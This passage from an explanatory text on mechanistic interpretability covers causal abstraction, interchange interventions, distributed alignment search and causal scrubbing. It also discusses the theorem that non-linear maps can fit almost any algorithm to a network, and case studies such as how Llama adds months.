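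Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a few examples, neural networks appear to represent many concepts that people recognise, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This evidence makes the hypothesis plausible but does not show that the shared concepts are natural latents. The theorem also covers only what a latent contains, so a network could represent a natural latent and still compute with it in an unexpected way.

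Where a natural latent exists, it is the single best abstraction in a precise sense, but only for a particular choice of X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide their observations. Physical objects are often far apart, which suggests a division. In a neural network, someone has to choose which sets of activations to compare, and a different choice can give a different natural latent or none.

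## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Researchers can often easily think of a simple algorithm that would solve a network's task, but finding out whether the network carries it out is harder, because other mechanisms could give the same outputs. They can test this by making matching changes inside the network and the algorithm and checking whether their outputs still agree. Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test.

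### From steps to interventions

Causal abstraction treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. The network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and the algorithm's variables are the quantities it computes on the way to an answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, build on a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017. A high-level model H is an exact transformation of a detailed model L if, for every intervention i that has a high-level translation,

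τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

Here L(i) is the list of values that all of L's variables take after the intervention i. The map τ translates these into values of H's variables, and ω translates i into an intervention on H. This is Jenner's consistency condition with interventions in place of steps. The error that Beckers and colleagues defined measures how far apart the two sides can be.

An exact transformation does not have to match each of the algorithm's variables to a particular part of the network. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern introduced constructive abstraction, which does require this. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and a map from the group's values to the variable's values. It ignores any leftover low-level variables. Geiger and colleagues show that one can build every such assignment by dropping some variables, merging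 others into groups, and merging values that make no difference. Constructive abstraction therefore covers both of Jenner's ways of simplifying a network, which are keeping only some parts and merging parts.

In the counting network, for example, h1 and h2 together can stand for the number of ones, with (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) standing for 0, 1 and 2. If we run the network on the input (0, 0) but force the hidden units to (1, 0), the output becomes 1. The algorithm also outputs 1 if we force its count to 1. The other cases match too, so the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network on binary inputs. If we force only h2 to 0 on the input (1, 1), the hidden units become (2, 0), which does not stand for any count. This intervention has no translation, so its result is not evidence against the algorithm.

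### Swapping in values from another input

We could write down the map for the counting network by hand. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activations stand for which values, so researchers use activations that the network produces. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a source input and record the activations of one group. They then run it on a base input, replace the group's activations with the recorded ones, and finish the forward pass. They make the same swap in the algorithm, using the variable the group is supposed to represent.

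Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the hierarchical equality task. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm is

Y1 = (x1 == x2)

Y2 = (x3 == x4)

output = (Y1 == Y2)

where "==" gives true if the two sides are the same and false otherwise. The table shows what happens in the algorithm when Y1 comes from a different input.

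| | Shapes | Y1 | Y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | true | false | false |
| Source | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
| Base with Y1 from the source | as in the base | false | false | true |

If the network carries out the algorithm, it should now answer true. Neither input alone produces this answer, so the network cannot reach it by repeating the output of either run. If it answers true, that is evidence that the swapped activations carry the result of the first comparison and that the rest of the network uses this result as the algorithm does. The activations may also carry other information, such as the shapes themselves, because the map can send many different activations to "false".

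Geiger and colleagues first built a network by hand to carry out this algorithm, with four hidden units for each pair. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, one supplying Y1 and the other Y2. The network matched the algorithm in every case.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy. This is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the base and the source are always the same input, the accuracy is how often the network and the algorithm give the same output.

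A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality perfectly, but someone aligns Y1 with units that have no effect on the output. If the shapes are random, the first pair matches in a third of all inputs, so the base and the source have the same Y1 with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. In those cases the algorithm predicts no change in the output, and the network's output doesn't change either, so the useless alignment scores 56 per cent.

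### Learning where a variable is

Researchers originally had to guess which units to swap. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a wrong guess can miss causal structure. There may also be no right group of units, because networks often store a variable as a direction across many activations.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes the logical AND of two binary inputs. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit's activation depends on both inputs. The input (0, 1) gives the activations (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 0) gives (0.94, −0.34). The output is 1 if the inputs, recovered by undoing the rotation, add up to 2.

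If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), replacing x1 with its value from the source should give the inputs (1, 1) and the output 1. But replacing the first hidden unit's value with its value from the source gives the hidden values (0.94, 0.94), from which the network recovers inputs that add up to about 1.77, so it outputs 0. If we undo the rotation, replace the first number and rotate back, we get (1.28, 0.60), and the network outputs 1 as predicted.

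The angle is known here. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and co-authors introduced in 2023, learns the rotation for a trained network:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network to look for it, and the number of dimensions k that it may occupy.
2. Start with k arbitrary directions at right angles to each other, which form the columns of a matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations h_base and h_source.
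4. Replace h_base with h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base). This gives the activations their source values along the k directions and leaves everything else as it was.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap, and adjust R to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure the interchange-intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the search.

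Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on hierarchical equality. Its weights did not show whether it carried out the algorithm, but the search found a rotation under which it did. Testing the rotation on held-out pairs shows whether it works beyond the examples used to find it. Restricting the search to rotations also matters, because flexible non-linear maps can match very different algorithms to the same network.

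### Resampling whatever should not matter

In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a related test designed to give a whole explanation a single score. The researchers write the explanation as a simplified graph and specify which part of the network corresponds to each node. They then replace as many activations as the explanation allows. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

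Suppose we want to test the hierarchical equality algorithm on the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The algorithm uses only the fact that the first pair matches, not which shapes are in it. We can therefore take the first group's activations from a random input whose first pair also matches, such as two squares. The third and fourth shapes should not affect this group, so they can come from another random input. The second group's activations come from a random input whose second pair does not match, and any other activations can come from any input. If the network carries out the algorithm, it should still answer false.

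In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output and makes a new random choice at every node. Unlike interchange-intervention accuracy, it makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged.

Redwood argues for replacing an unimportant part's activations with its activations on other inputs. It argues against setting them to zero or to their average, as Gao and colleagues later did with the nodes they switched off. Researchers usually want to claim that a part carries no information relevant to the task. Deleting the part tests a different claim, because the network may rely on receiving activations of a typical size. Deleting it can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

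Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its researchers had an explanation in three parts:

- Three attention heads supply the important information. Two check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equally many of each kind, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened.
- The two heads that count get their information from the first position, where an earlier head has stored the proportion of opening brackets.
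- The third head uses the nesting depth at every position.

The score is 100 per cent if the network's error is unchanged and 0 per cent if the error is as large as with shuffled labels. The first two claims together scored 88 per cent, the first and third 84 per cent, and all three 72 per cent. The full explanation allowed so many swaps that a single run could combine activations from 51 inputs. The drop in score as the explanation became more specific suggests that the details were partly wrong or incomplete.

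Redwood also tested a well-known account of "induction heads", attention heads that help a language model continue repeated text, for example by predicting B after A if "A B" appeared earlier. In the simple account, a head looks for an earlier copy of the current word and repeats what followed. This account scored only 35 per cent. The score rose to 86 per cent after the researchers revised the account to let the head compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), allow more information to reach it, and treat three earlier heads separately.

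One of Redwood's authors later said the work had mainly contributed negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability within months. The author doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition in small transformers had held up quite well under a similar test. The scores are compatible with both views, since they show that a convincing explanation can leave out much of what a network does and that researchers can use the test to improve it.

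### Checking the test on known mechanisms

A low score on a trained network could mean that either the explanation or the test is bad. To distinguish these possibilities, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues applied causal scrubbing to small computations whose mechanisms they had written themselves (*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, 2023).

One computation added four digits in the order ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. The researchers tested 24 explanations, one for each order of the digits. The correct explanation had an error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping x0 and x1 did not change the error, since their sum is the same in either order. The error grew as more of the intermediate sums were wrong, so in this case it was a good measure of how wrong an explanation was.

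Other false explanations received perfect scores. In one example, the computation adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false explanation is that the last number doesn't matter, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
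| −1 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| either | the same | 1/2 | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the explanation scores 100 per cent. The swaps improve some answers and make others worse, and the changes cancel out. This cannot happen with a network that makes no errors, because swaps cannot improve its answers. Scheurer and colleagues therefore recommend caution with networks that perform poorly on the task, and advise looking at the error on individual inputs.

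A commenter on these results suggested scoring an explanation by the most damaging set of swaps it allows rather than by the average. One of the researchers thought this would catch their main examples of cancellation but might be a less informative measure of how wrong an explanation is.

The explanation "x0 is greater than x1" also passed causal scrubbing for a computation that tests whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1. For positive numbers, these always give the same answer. The explanation had a single node for the whole comparison, so it did not specify how the comparison works. A one-node explanation describes only behaviour, but researchers can make it more specific by splitting the node into several, each with its own part of the network.

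### Where the tests disagree

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should change nothing if the explanation is true, so an explanation that allows no swaps goes untested. Suppose someone claims that h1 and h2 in the counting network each store the whole input, and that the network computes XOR from the value of x1 stored in h1 and the value of x2 stored in h2. The claim is false because h1 has the same value for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

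Causal scrubbing can replace h1 only with its activation on an input that has the same stored value. If the stored value is the whole input, the only such input is the original one, so the replacement changes nothing and the false explanation scores 100 per cent.

We can detect the error with an interchange intervention. With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, swapping h1 should change the stored x1 to 0 and leave the stored x2 at 1, so the predicted output is 1. The network instead outputs 0 − 2·1 = −2. Across all 16 combinations of base and source, swapping h1 gives the predicted output in only 6.

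Interchange-intervention accuracy can also be misleading, because it compares only final outputs. An algorithm can include a variable that never affects its answer. If someone aligns this variable with network units that also have no effect, every swap leaves the outputs of both the algorithm and the network unchanged, as predicted. The score can therefore be perfect even if nothing in the network represents the variable.

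One way to close this gap is to check each of the algorithm's steps separately. Researchers need an explicit map from the network's activations to each of the algorithm's variables. After each step, they compare the variable's value in the algorithm with the value the map computes from the activations. An invented variable fails this test if no map can compute it from the activations. The test is close to Jenner's original consistency condition. Lorenz and Tull propose a similarly strict form of causal abstraction, in which each of the algorithm's mechanisms must correspond to a part of the network, but they leave open how often typical examples satisfy it.

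Checking steps separately can miss other errors if researchers use only activations from ordinary runs. For example, a network might compute its answer twice and output the average, while the explanation mentions only one of the two computations. Both give the same answer on every ordinary input, so each step passes. An interchange intervention on the computation the explanation mentions makes the network average two different answers, and the explanation fails. Whether it should fail depends on its purpose, because it describes a mechanism that is enough to produce the output but not everything that affects the output.

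Causal scrubbing is stricter than interchange interventions in one respect. If one unit feeds two later units, causal scrubbing can give each later unit an activation from a different input, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention gives both the same activation. No single test is the strictest in every case, so an explanation that passes several tests has better support than one that passes only the test its proponents prefer.

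### Different algorithms for different inputs

If a middling share of interchange interventions succeed, say 70 per cent, the algorithm may be mostly right or seriously misleading. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) consider the possibility that a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They used distributed alignment search to look in each of its 12 layers for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the total. In the first four layers, they found the three numbers stored separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, every account was only partly accurate, except the uninformative one in which the network adds all three numbers at once. The sum of the first two numbers scored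 higher than the sums of the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore divided the inputs among several algorithms. For each algorithm, they recorded which swaps between pairs of inputs gave the predicted result. They then added the inputs with the best records to that algorithm's group until the accuracy reached a chosen threshold. They assigned inputs that fitted none of these algorithms to a further algorithm that makes no claim about intermediate steps. The more inputs they could assign to the other algorithms, the stronger the explanation.

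On a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". When the researchers required every swap to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than half the inputs, but two combinations of algorithms covered 75 and 88 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent of swaps to succeed, single algorithms also covered all the inputs, so combining them brought no benefit.

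These figures measure how well the descriptions fit, not how well they predict. Pîslar and colleagues grouped the inputs using the same swaps that produced the scores, and they counted only swaps within a group. An explanation of why the network treats some inputs differently would be more convincing, particularly if it could predict how the network handles a new input.

### How Llama adds months

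Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, applied these methods to a larger model that they had not trained for the task. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" On questions that did not go beyond one full cycle, the model was right 82 per cent of the time for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours.

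Llama represents the months in a circle, so it might answer by moving around the circle. It could also compute 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for any other numbers, and then convert 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines its inputs. They searched separately for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer, using at most 8 dimensions for months. For example, if they moved the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December, which is two months after October.

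Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, such swaps succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time for both the starting month and the number to add. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer succeeded almost every time. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. These results are strong evidence that the model combines the inputs at this point, but they fit both accounts of how it does so.

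To distinguish the accounts, the researchers moved activations from one task to another. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. At layer 18, these swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for all three cyclic tasks. For months, their accuracy was about the same as the model's without intervention.

They also moved results from questions about months into ordinary sums. The model then gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It gave different numbers for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. A mechanism that only moved around a circle of 12 months would have lost this difference. Even when the model answered a question about months wrongly, it had often computed the right sum. Moving the result from these questions into an addition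 problem produced the correct number 63 per cent of the time.

Feucht and colleagues also found 28 units in the feed-forward part of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the total there, that write to the directions where the sum is stored. Setting these units to zero reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in that part to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 units form groups that track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The two units with a cycle of 2 help to distinguish odd sums from even ones. No group has a cycle of 7, 12 or 24, the cycles one would expect if the model did its arithmetic in weekdays, months or hours.

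Setting units to zero has the drawbacks that Redwood described, but here the results agree with those from swaps. Together they are good evidence that the model uses ordinary addition, although swaps between tasks failed often enough that other mechanisms may also contribute. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and only questions that count forwards. They also did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February.

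## The objection that any network fits any algorithm

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm together with a map that locates the algorithm's variables in the network. If researchers can choose any map, almost any algorithm may pass. Philosophers raised the same worry about computation in general long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

### Stones that compute

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts by asking what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early answer required only a mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's states, under which the physical changes match the computational steps. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this requirement is far too weak, because such a mapping exists between almost any physical system and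 almost any computation.

Suppose a stone in the sun warms from 20 to 21, 22 and then 23 degrees. On the input (1, 1), the counting network goes through four memory states. If we map 20 degrees to the first memory state, 21 to the second and so on, every change in the stone matches a step of the network, and the stone has "computed" that 1 XOR 1 is 0. But this answer comes entirely from the mapping, which we wrote by looking at the network's memory states.

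David Chalmers (1996) replied that the system must also be one that would go through the right states in circumstances that did not arise. In his account, a computation's state has several components, and the system must divide into parts that correspond to these components and influence one another as the components do. The stone does not meet this requirement because no part of it corresponds to x2, so we cannot change x2 from 1 to 0 and see whether the stone goes through the states for (1, 0).

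The objection can apply even to causal abstraction, which uses interchange interventions to check this kind of alternative case. A map can do part of the computation while all the alternative cases still come out right. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example, a small circuit that solves a version of the hierarchical equality task in which the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The circuit stores whether the first pair matches as D1 and the final answer as D2. It computes D2 directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output.

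The circuit never stores Y2, the variable that the previous section's algorithm used for whether the second pair matches. But we can recover it from the stored values, because Y2 = (D1 == D2). Since Y1 is D1, we can re-express the circuit's state in the algorithm's variables without losing information.

If the first pair matches and the second does not, D1 is true and D2 is false, so Y1 is true and Y2 is false. Suppose we change Y1 to false but not Y2. According to the algorithm, the output should then be true. When we translate the new values back, D1 becomes false and D2 becomes (false == false), which is true, so the circuit outputs true. The circuit also gives the output we expect for every other swap. But D1 has no effect on the circuit's output. We changed the output by writing the predicted answer into D2, and we compared Y1 with Y2 ourselves when we translated the values. Geiger,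 Harding and Icard use the example to ask whether we would want to say that such a circuit implements the algorithm.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a similar trick works very widely if nothing restricts the alignment map, the invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations before a swap. Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. The theorem concerns a network and an algorithm that meet five assumptions:

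- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one place to spare in each layer.
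- The network solves the task, so without any swaps it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

Under these assumptions, there is always an alignment map that gives the algorithm an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, even if the source values come from runs that themselves contain swaps.

To see how the proof works, suppose a network solves the hierarchical equality task with three shapes and keeps all 81 inputs distinct. We want to show that one of its layers contains Y1.

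1. Number the inputs from 1 to 81. Choose a map that writes the input's number into every coordinate of the re-expressed activations. With two coordinates, input 12 becomes (12, 12) and input 57 becomes (57, 57).
2. Assign the first coordinate to Y1. It determines Y1 because it determines the whole input.
3. Take input 12 as the base and input 57 as the source, and swap the first coordinate. The result is (57, 12). No ordinary run gives two different numbers, so we are still free to decide which activations (57, 12) stands for.
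4. Run the algorithm on input 12 with Y1 taken from input 57. Find unused activations that make the network give the same answer, and let (57, 12) stand for them.
5. Do the same for all the other pairs of different inputs.

The resulting map is a lookup table with 81 × 80 = 6,480 entries for swaps, which we filled in by running the algorithm. We could build an equally good table for an algorithm that copies the first shape and does all the comparing in its last step. Checking the algorithm's variables one at a time would not expose the trick either, because each coordinate contains enough information to work out all the variables.

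When there are infinitely many inputs, the runs and swaps still never use up the available activations, because they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there are too many real numbers to be numbered that way. If the algorithm's variables are in several layers, the proof builds the map one layer at a time.

Sutter and colleagues summarise their result as "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm", but the fifth assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The theorem therefore affects claims about which of several possible mechanisms produces the network's behaviour, but not claims about the behaviour itself.

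Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights meet the second assumption with probability 1, but the counting network does not meet it, because its hidden units take the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Although a map can supply computation that the network does not do, it cannot restore information that the network has discarded, so the claim that the hidden layer stores each input separately fails under every map.

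### Maps that researchers can find

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of map. The simplest picked out groups of individual units, the linear maps were essentially rotations, and the non-linear maps were small neural networks that can also run backwards. Adding layers made the non-linear maps more powerful.

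For the hierarchical equality task, each object was a list of four numbers instead of a shape. A network with three layers of 16 units learned to solve the task almost perfectly. With non-linear maps, the algorithm that makes two comparisons fitted every layer with close to perfect accuracy. With linear maps, it fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones, which a researcher might have taken to show where the network keeps the results of the comparisons. The most powerful maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

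The same thing happened in another task, where the network could compute a logical formula either as written or in a shorter, factored form. In the later layers, linear maps fitted the factored form better than the formula as written. Non-linear maps fitted both almost perfectly, so the test no longer separated the two algorithms.

For one equality-task algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had discarded the object's identity, but no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations. However, inputs whose comparisons had the same results could have extremely similar activations, which probably makes the object hard to extract. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy on 1.28 million was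 no more than 55 per cent. The map was probably too small to hold the kind of table the proof requires. Powerful maps therefore don't fit every algorithm in practice, even where a perfect map should exist.

Sutter and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on the indirect-object task. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to name the person Kristi gives it to. The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights learn this task, but those with 31 million and 70 million do not.

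With non-linear maps, the algorithm reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. It also aligned, though less well, with the trained 31-million and 70-million models. These models violate the fifth assumption, but the proof needs that assumption only for runs without a swap. A swap creates a combination that ordinary runs don't produce, and a flexible map can translate it into activations that give the right answer, so a model can score perfectly on swaps even if it cannot do the task by itself.

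### Whether the maps work on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of "extreme overfitting". A model overfits if it matches the examples it was fitted to without capturing a rule that extends to others. Building the lookup table requires knowing exactly how the network responds to every set of activations and what the algorithm outputs for every swap. If we filled in only half of the 6,480 entries, they would not determine the rest. The theorem therefore does not show whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

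The maps in the experiments worked on examples the researchers had held back, so they were not lookup tables. Sutter and colleagues do not know what made this possible. In the indirect-object task, the held-back sentences were new but contained names from the training sentences. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one scored fairly high.

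This is the best evidence so far that a stricter test can separate a model that has learned a task from one that has not. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. But the theorem still holds, because it guarantees a map that works for every possible input. Requiring success on new inputs makes such a map much harder to find by fitting examples. Researchers also still have to choose which inputs count as new, since testing on new names exposed the untrained model but testing on new sentences did not.

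### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, which makes the choice of maps explicit. Researchers still have to choose the class, and on this account the right one depends on what they want from the explanation.

The usual choice is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, because its proof needs a map that can send each combination to any activations we choose, and a rotation cannot do that. The restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features as directions in their activations, or as flat spaces spanned by several directions. If a network encodes a variable in some other way, a linear search may miss it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

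A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that found linearly encoded variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks, and they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Llama represents the months on a circle, which fits the broader version of the hypothesis because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can pick out a plane. Linear encoding would also be useful because later layers could easily read the variables.

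Some other networks are exceptions. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, to repeat sequences. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activations along that direction. If a symbol occurred twice, both positions were stored along the same line, so no linear map could separate them.

Interchange interventions with linear maps cannot settle whether the linear hypothesis is true, because they assume it. Comparing different kinds of map gives some indirect evidence. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, whereas the most powerful non-linear maps were nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Sutter and colleagues say this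 inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, so they too may perform part of the computation themselves.

Another option is to allow any map but penalize complex ones, in line with Jenner's requirement that the map be simple. For a large task, any fixed limit on complexity rules out the lookup table, whose size grows with the number of pairs of inputs. But researchers still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. They faced the same problem with probes, small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable on its own instead of finding it in the network. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but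 never settled the debate.

Comparisons with untrained networks may make the choice less arbitrary. For the 410-million-parameter model, non-linear maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only once the model was well into training. Researchers could therefore report the simplest map that works for the trained network and the simplest that works for the same network before training. If the two are equally complex, the alignment is poor evidence that the network learned the algorithm.

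### Many explanations with simple maps

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single explanation. The counting network has at least two explanations, even if we use its hidden units as they are. In one, h1 and h2 together stand for the number of ones. In the other, h1 stands for "at least one input is on", h2 stands for "both inputs are on", and the answer is 1 if the first statement is true and the second is false. If we treat outputs above ½ as 1 and all others as 0, the second algorithm also passes every interchange intervention. For example, if we take the value of h1 from the input (1, 1) and the value of h2 from (0, 1), the network outputs 2, which we treat as 1, as the algorithm predicts.

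Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases systematically. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of each circuit's units. They found 45,543 complete interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

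They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 mappings with 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with different numbers of units per hidden layer and trained on different logic gates:

| | Median with 2 units per layer | Median with 5 units per layer | Networks with exactly one |
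|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 | none |
| Mappings of algorithms | 8 | 3,700 | under 2 per cent |

The first row is an undercount because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

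These numbers probably make the disagreement look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places. By this standard, the two accounts of the counting network are incompatible, but both are correct, and the number of ones determines both statements in the second account. A network may also compute the same thing in two places. Logic gates with two inputs have only four input combinations, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might not have the problem, but they think someone would need to show why.

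In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### Accepting several explanations or comparing networks

Researchers may not need a unique explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could similarly accept any explanation of a network that is good enough for predicting or controlling it. They mention a dispute about distributed alignment search as an example. Critics had shown that a swap can change a network's output through a normally inactive pathway, so the resulting explanation may misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied in part that the explanation could still be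 used to predict and control what the network does.

This position accepts the theorem and chooses an explanation according to what the explanation is for. Some purposes rule out more algorithms than others. Every algorithm the theorem covers predicts the network's ordinary outputs correctly, so predicting those outputs is not enough to choose between them. Predicting the effect of damage to a particular part of the network is more demanding.

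Depending on our purpose, we may also prefer an explanation that fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that solves the equality task except for one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as the same. An algorithm with this mistake built in would fit the network perfectly. The correct algorithm fits slightly less well, but it is simpler and lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair.

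Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without naming an algorithm. Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. The score is close to 0 if a network's own variants are consistently more similar to it than the other network is, and close to 1 if similarity doesn't distinguish the variants from the other network.

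Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six designs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of transformers with the same design had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs, so the score also reflected broader similarities between algorithms.

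They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If a small model shares an interpretation with a large one, researchers could study the small one instead.

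The method still depends on a choice of maps, because it compares activations using linear transformations. If two networks encoded the same variables in different non-linear ways, the method could wrongly classify them as working differently. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva also had to know which parts did not matter, so they relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.

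## Why describe the mechanism and not only the behaviour

An accurate description of a network's mechanism is hard to find and hard to test, and in *Research agenda* Jenner himself asks whether anybody needs one. He imagines a simple Python program that is guaranteed to behave much like a network but uses an entirely different algorithm. He grants that this program would still be extremely useful, because people ultimately want good behaviour.

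His answer is a hypothesis that, for complicated computations, approximating the internal structure is the most tractable way to get a robust approximation of the behaviour. He admits that he has little to support this beyond intuition and some examples, and he expects it to hold, at best, for approximations that have to work across many inputs. For a narrow range of inputs, one could train a simpler model from scratch, but nothing would guarantee that it responds to other inputs as the network does.

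### Two networks with the same truth table

The counting network computes XOR from the sum of its inputs. Another network with two hidden units computes XOR by comparing them:

y = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

At most one of these hidden units is on at a time, and the output is the distance between x1 and x2. The two networks agree on all four binary inputs but not on other numbers:

| x1 | x2 | Counting network | Comparing network |
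|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | −8 | 0 |

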